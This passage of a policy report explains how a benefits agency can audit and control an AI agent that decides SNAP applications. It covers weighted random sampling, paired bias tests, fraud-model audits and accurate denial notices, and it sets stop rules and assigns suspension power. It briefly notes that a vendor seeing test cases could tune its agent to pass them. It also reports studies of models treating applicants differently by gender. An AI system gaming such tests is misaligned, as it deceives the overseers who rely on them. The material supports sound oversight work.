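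Appeals reveal some of these mistakes, but only among people who appeal, so an auditor may learn little from them. In 2024, for example, Medicare Advantage insurers, which run private health plans for older and disabled Americans, fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals and won 80.7 percent of those appeals, according to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the research group KFF.

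Appeals therefore reversed about 9 percent of all the refusals. Nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. The overall error rate would be 18 percent if a tenth of them were wrong and 54 percent if half were.

### How unemployment insurance checks its denials

American unemployment insurance has used a better method since 2001. Under the federal Benefit Accuracy Measurement program, each state draws a random sample of its payments and denials every week, and trained investigators recheck those claims with claimants, employers and other sources. They record 15 of the facts as they stood before and after the investigation, so the agency can see which one was wrong. States sampled about 24,000 payments and 24,000 denials for the 2024 report, according to the Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*.

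The program separately samples denials for earning too little to qualify, for leaving or losing a job in a way that disqualifies the worker, and for failing a continuing requirement such as looking for work. The error rates below come from *Workers Denied* (O’Rourke, 2025), which the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, published as a guide to the data.

| Reason for denial | Wrong denials, 2023 | Share of wrong denials the agency had resolved | Claimant not interviewed, 2024 |
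|---|---|---|---|
| Earned too little | 11.3% | 13.1% | 56% |
| How the job ended | 11.1% | 2.2% | 50% |
| Continuing requirements | 12.9% | 10.5% | 41% |

The third column shows how rarely agencies correct these mistakes themselves. The samples imply nearly 590,000 wrong denials in a year, when scaled up to all denials, for low earnings and continuing requirements alone, though some people received more than one.

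The program estimates the dollar value of wrong payments but not of wrong denials. In fiscal 2025, 14.9 percent of unemployment benefit money was improper, according to the federal payment accuracy page *Employment & Training Administration*. The best estimate O'Rourke found for wrong denials is from a 1998 pilot, which suggested that they cost workers an amount equal to over 3 percent of regular state benefits. At fiscal 2025 spending levels, that would be more than $1.1 billion.

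The investigations also show that wrong denials have different causes, which need different fixes. Many states have to look at a worker's more recent wages if her older ones fall short, but only 39 percent of people denied for low earnings in those states got a decision on the recent wages. An agent could run that second calculation every time. Better data would help less with disputes over how a job ended, because in half of the wrong denials of that kind, the agency had already identified the problem and then took the wrong action.

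Investigators check only the reason the state gave for the denial, a weakness that a benefits agency should avoid copying. If the state said a worker had quit, they don't check whether she had earned enough to qualify. Some denials that count as wrong therefore went to people who were ineligible for another reason or had not claimed benefits for that week.

Investigators also failed to interview the claimant in 41 to 56 percent of sampled denials, compared with 19 percent of sampled payments. They still finish about 98 percent of cases using other sources, but an employer's records won't show that a worker misunderstood a question. If the people they can't reach are more likely to have been wrongly denied, the published rates of wrongful denial are too low.

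States also have little reason to act on the results. The Department of Labor's quarterly scorecard sets a limit of 10 percent on improper payments and a target of 87 percent for on-time first payments, but it lists no rate of wrong denials. SNAP's financial penalties don't count wrong denials either.

### Sampling approvals, denials and abandoned applications

A SNAP agency could use the same method for its agent and extend it to people who give up. Unemployment investigators sample only payments and formal denials, so they never see a worker who abandoned the form halfway. The audit would have five steps:

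1. Sort all applications from a given period into approved, denied and abandoned. Abandoned ones include forms that people started and never filed, and applications they withdrew.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, using software that the agent can't influence.
3. Give investigators the files without the agent's decisions. They contact the applicant, her employer and anyone else who can confirm the facts, and check every condition as it stood on the date of the decision.
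4. Weight the results by the size of each group.
5. Pay the people who were wrongly denied, and search for other cases with the same cause.

The date in step 3 matters because circumstances change. If the aide's shifts come back in October, that doesn't make a denial in August correct. An agency would also have to make taking part voluntary or get federal agreement, because SNAP rules restrict demands for extra proof from selected households.

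Suppose a state handles 100,000 applications in a year and samples 1,200 of them.

| Outcome | Applications | Sampled | Eligible in sample | Estimated eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60,000 | 300 | 288 | 57,600 |
| Denied | 30,000 | 600 | 102 | 5,100 |
| Abandoned | 10,000 | 300 | 90 | 3,000 |

The state has an estimated 65,700 eligible applicants, and 8,100 of them, or 12 percent, got nothing. Without the weights, the estimate would be 40 percent (192 of the 480 eligible people in the sample), which is far too high because the audit deliberately sampled a larger share of denials and abandoned applications than of approvals.

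The sample size of 600 denials comes from a standard formula. If the true error rate is *p* and the agency wants its estimate to be within *E* of that rate 95 percent of the time, it needs 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*² cases. About 17 percent of SNAP's adverse decisions were inaccurate in fiscal 2023, so an agency might expect a similar rate. To estimate it to within 3 percentage points, the agency needs 1.96² × 0.17 × 0.83 / 0.03², or about 602 cases. If each case takes six hours, two investigators would need about a year to review them all.

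Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many cases. The unemployment program requires a sample of only 150 denials of each type from each state, which gives a margin of about 6 points at the same error rate. A sample of about that size is enough to find serious problems. California's error rate for continuing requirements was 36 percent, based on 128 cases, and even the bottom of its plausible range, about 28 percent, is more than twice the national rate. But the sample is too small to show whether a state has improved when its rate drops from 12 percent one year to 9 percent the next.

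The same limit applies to groups of applicants. If 5 percent of the people denied have limited English, a random sample of 600 denials will include only about 30 of them. An agency that wants to know how the agent treats them has to sample them separately and then weight the results.

To audit delays, auditors must follow applications from the day they arrive. Suppose 1,000 people apply in June. By the end of July, the agency has decided 850 cases on time and 50 late, and 100 are still open past the deadline. A report on finished cases would show 5.6 percent late, but 15 percent of all applications missed the deadline. Auditors should also read a sample of the open files to see why each is still open. If a file has been on hold for three weeks for a document the agency already has, the delay is the agent's error, even though nobody has decided the case yet.

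### Tests before the agent sees a real family

Random audits find mistakes after they have affected someone, but before launch an agency can test the agent on invented applications whose correct outcomes are already agreed. These should go through the whole system, including the upload page and the document reader, because a blurred photograph can cause a false denial even if the agent applies the rules correctly. The vendor shouldn't see the cases in advance, or it could adjust the agent to pass them.

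Even if the agent wrongly denies none of 300 eligible test families, its true error rate on similar families could still be as high as 1 percent, which would be 657 families in a state with 65,700 eligible applicants. Real applicants will also have problems that the test writers never thought of.

Paired applications test whether the agent responds to details that should make no difference. The agency submits the same facts twice, changing only the applicant's name or replacing a fluent letter with one translated by an app. The agent should make the same decision, request the same documents and take the same amount of time in both cases.

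Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, ran an experiment of this kind. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots and added identically worded questions to the end, so the models' input differed only in how a person wrote and what she had talked about. One hundred of the questions concerned eligibility for 50 US government benefits, with two versions for each benefit: one where the person qualified and one where she didn't.

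Both models tested, versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible than to tell men, although the rules did not depend on gender. The average differences look small, with most of the plotted coefficients under 0.1 in log odds. A coefficient of 0.1 would move a 50% chance by about 2.5 percentage points. But even a one-point difference would affect thousands of people in a large program.

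The study measured the models' consistency, not their accuracy. If a model tells women less often that they qualify, it might be wrongly discouraging eligible women, correctly turning away ineligible ones, or both. An agency should therefore report these two outcomes separately. Kearney and colleagues also note that some people may have stated their gender outright, and that the jump from an unrelated conversation to a benefits question was artificial. Both models are now old, so the exact results matter less than the method.

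The system described in the previous section should be less vulnerable, because ordinary code makes the decision from a table of facts, without using the letter. But the model that fills in the table does read the letter, and it might record a confident applicant's rent as a fact and a hesitant applicant's rent as a question. The agency therefore has to test the whole system, not just the code.

Language models can also give different answers to identical files, so some pairs will differ by chance. Suppose the agency submits 1,000 pairs and the decisions differ in 30. If the fluent letter did better in 22 of those and the translated one in 8, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 2 percent of the time. A split of 16 to 14 would suggest that the agent is erratic but doesn't favor either group. That is still a fault, because the agent would be denying some families by chance.

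### Two audits of fraud-risk models

Britain and the Netherlands have both tested whether fraud-risk models treat groups differently. The British benefits department uses a model to flag risky requests for Universal Credit advances. The model directly saved less than £5 million in three years. In February 2024, the department's analysis found statistically significant differences in whom the model selected, by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for differences by race or sex. It kept using the model, partly because staff make the final decision on each advance.

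A difference in selection rates isn't enough to show that a model is unfair, because fraud might be more common in one group. The false-flag rate (*f* in the formula from the first section) is what matters to honest applicants, so the department would need it for each group. If a model wrongly flags 4 percent of honest applicants under 25 and 2 percent of those over 50, the younger ones are twice as likely to face an unnecessary check, whatever the fraud rate in either group. To measure false-flag rates, investigators have to check randomly chosen applicants as well as the ones the model flags.

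Amsterdam's Smart Check model scored welfare applications to decide which ones staff should investigate. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals, so the city reweighted its training data, and the gap shrank in tests. When the city tried the model on real applications for three months in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The model also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right ones, and the city ended the project.

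Amsterdam had done more than most governments do, but its tests before launch still failed to predict how the model would behave. Past investigations are a poor sample of future applicants because officials chose whom to investigate. After a fair result before launch, an agency should therefore begin with only a small trial and measure the same gaps again with real cases.

### Notices that tell people what would work

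Auditors should also check the agent's notices, because a correct denial with a misleading notice can leave an eligible family without benefits for months. Suppose the aide has sent neither her pay stubs nor a statement about whether her brother shares meals, and either omission is enough to deny her. If the notice mentions only the pay stubs, she may reapply with those and be denied again for the missing statement.

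*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) defines an explanation as having "recourse validity" if changing the facts it names could reverse the decision on the same request. A denial may have several reasons, each a minimal set of facts that is enough to cause the denial on its own. The notice gives recourse only if it names at least one fact from every set that the person could change.

A notice therefore needs to give only one reason if all the reasons depend on the same fact. If the aide's pay put her over both of SNAP's income limits, citing her pay would cover both. Her pay stubs and her brother's meals are separate facts, so the notice has to mention both.

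Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on denials under seven sets of rules, including simplified versions of those for SNAP, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing because it had too much in assets and because it already owned a suitable home. A model cited only the assets. That reason was true, but if the family spent down its savings and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

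When several reasons applied, 37 percent of the explanations that fully stated a true one would have left the person still denied. The results varied greatly by model:

| Models | Share of explanations that gave recourse |
|---|---|
| Five frontier models | 92–99% |
| Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
| Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% |

The frontier models' average fell to 84 percent when four or more independent reasons applied. The scoring behind these percentages is also lenient, because an explanation counts as a success if some change to the facts it names would work, even if it doesn't say which change. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, following their advice exactly as written worked in only 8 to 56 percent of cases.

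An auditor who checks only whether the stated reason is true will miss explanations that are true but not useful to act on. When Arunkumar V asked three language models to grade explanations for correctness, they gave 84 to 89 percent of them at least four points out of five, and their scores barely distinguished the useful ones from the rest. When the models were asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, the best grader ranked a useful explanation above a useless one about 97 percent of the time.

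Telling a model to explain what the person should change made little difference, but telling it to list every rule behind the denial helped all the weaker models. Giving it the complete list of reasons worked even better, and three small models then averaged 95 percent. An agency that has put its eligibility rules in code can do this easily. The code lists every failed condition, the model puts the list into plain language, and the code then changes those facts in a copy of the file to confirm that the person would be approved.

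The study used simplified rules, and its SNAP version covered only people living alone, so its figures don't measure how often real notices fail. It found that in many SNAP denials with several reasons, no realistic change would help, because at least one reason rested on something the applicant couldn't change, such as citizenship. In those cases, the notice should state this plainly and not send the applicant to collect pay stubs.

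A notice should also give the evidence for each reason, such as the pay figure the state used, the months it covers and its source. The aide can then see at once that the state used last spring's wages.

Notices must also tell people how to protect their claim during an appeal. In unemployment insurance, a worker who wins an appeal is paid only for the weeks she claimed, and O'Rourke notes that many denied workers may not realize they have to keep filing. State rules can also block payment. Investigators in Georgia found claims that had been wrongly denied for low earnings, but more than a quarter of them could not be paid, probably because the decisions had become final. Before starting an audit, an agency should make sure it has the power to reopen the cases in the sample.

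### What should stop the agent, and who decides

Arkansas cut home care hours for thousands of Medicaid patients after it adopted an algorithm. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that officials had not projected how large the cuts would be. No one on staff could explain how the algorithm worked until the state had used it for more than a year and a half. Without a projection or an explanation, officials can't tell whether a sudden fall in benefits is a malfunction or the intended result.

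In the same article, Amanda Renteria, who heads the nonprofit Code for America, recommends trying such systems in small counties first and watching for sharp drops in eligibility. An agency can set a numerical threshold for these drops. If 300 of every 1,000 weekly applications normally end in denial, a jump to 350 would happen by chance in fewer than one week in 1,000. The increase might still have an innocent cause, such as a new work requirement, so the agency should compare the trial counties with similar ones that don't use the agent.

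A count of denials can't reveal an agent that denies the usual number of people but picks the wrong ones. To detect this, investigators could check 50 random denials a week. If the agency tolerates errors in 5 percent of denials, it could stop the agent when eight or more of the 50 are wrong. At a 5 percent error rate, that would happen by chance about once in 300 weeks. If the rate rose to 17 percent, the check would catch it within two weeks about 87 percent of the time. The weekly check has to be quicker than the full investigation, so it should look for obvious mistakes and leave precise estimates of the error rate to the larger audit.

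The limits below are suggestions. An agency should set its own before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad result.

| What happens | What stops |
|---|---|
| Eight or more of 50 sampled denials are wrong | All denials the agent proposes |
| Denials jump well above the comparison counties | Proposed denials, until staff find the cause |
| Paired tests show a new gap after an update | The new version, and the old one returns |
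| The agent makes a fraud finding or another decision reserved for people | The whole agent, after a single case |
| Applications start missing legal deadlines because of the agent's checks | Optional checks and requests for documents |

The person who can suspend the agent shouldn't be someone whose budget depends on it. In Michigan and Australia, officials kept their systems running after lawyers or tribunals had told them what was wrong. A state could give this power to its head of quality control, who would report to the agency's director rather than the manager responsible for the payment error rate. That official should be able to stop the agent the same day without anyone's approval. Caseworkers should be able to take a single case away from the agent and report a pattern directly to that official.

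Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it. The agency could require signatures from its director and an outside auditor, along with a published account of what went wrong and the results of new tests. The vendor can supply evidence but shouldn't have a vote, since it loses money while the agent is off.

Suspension can also hurt the families it is meant to protect. If the state switches off an agent that handles most of its applications, the backlog could delay more people than the original fault did. It is usually better to stop only the part that failed. If denials are the problem, the agent can continue preparing approvals while caseworkers take over the denials, and the agency should keep enough trained staff to do that. Legal deadlines still apply in the meantime.

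Staff can then use the agent's version records to find and reopen the denials the faulty version made, starting with the families who have gone longest without money. They shouldn't wait for families to appeal.
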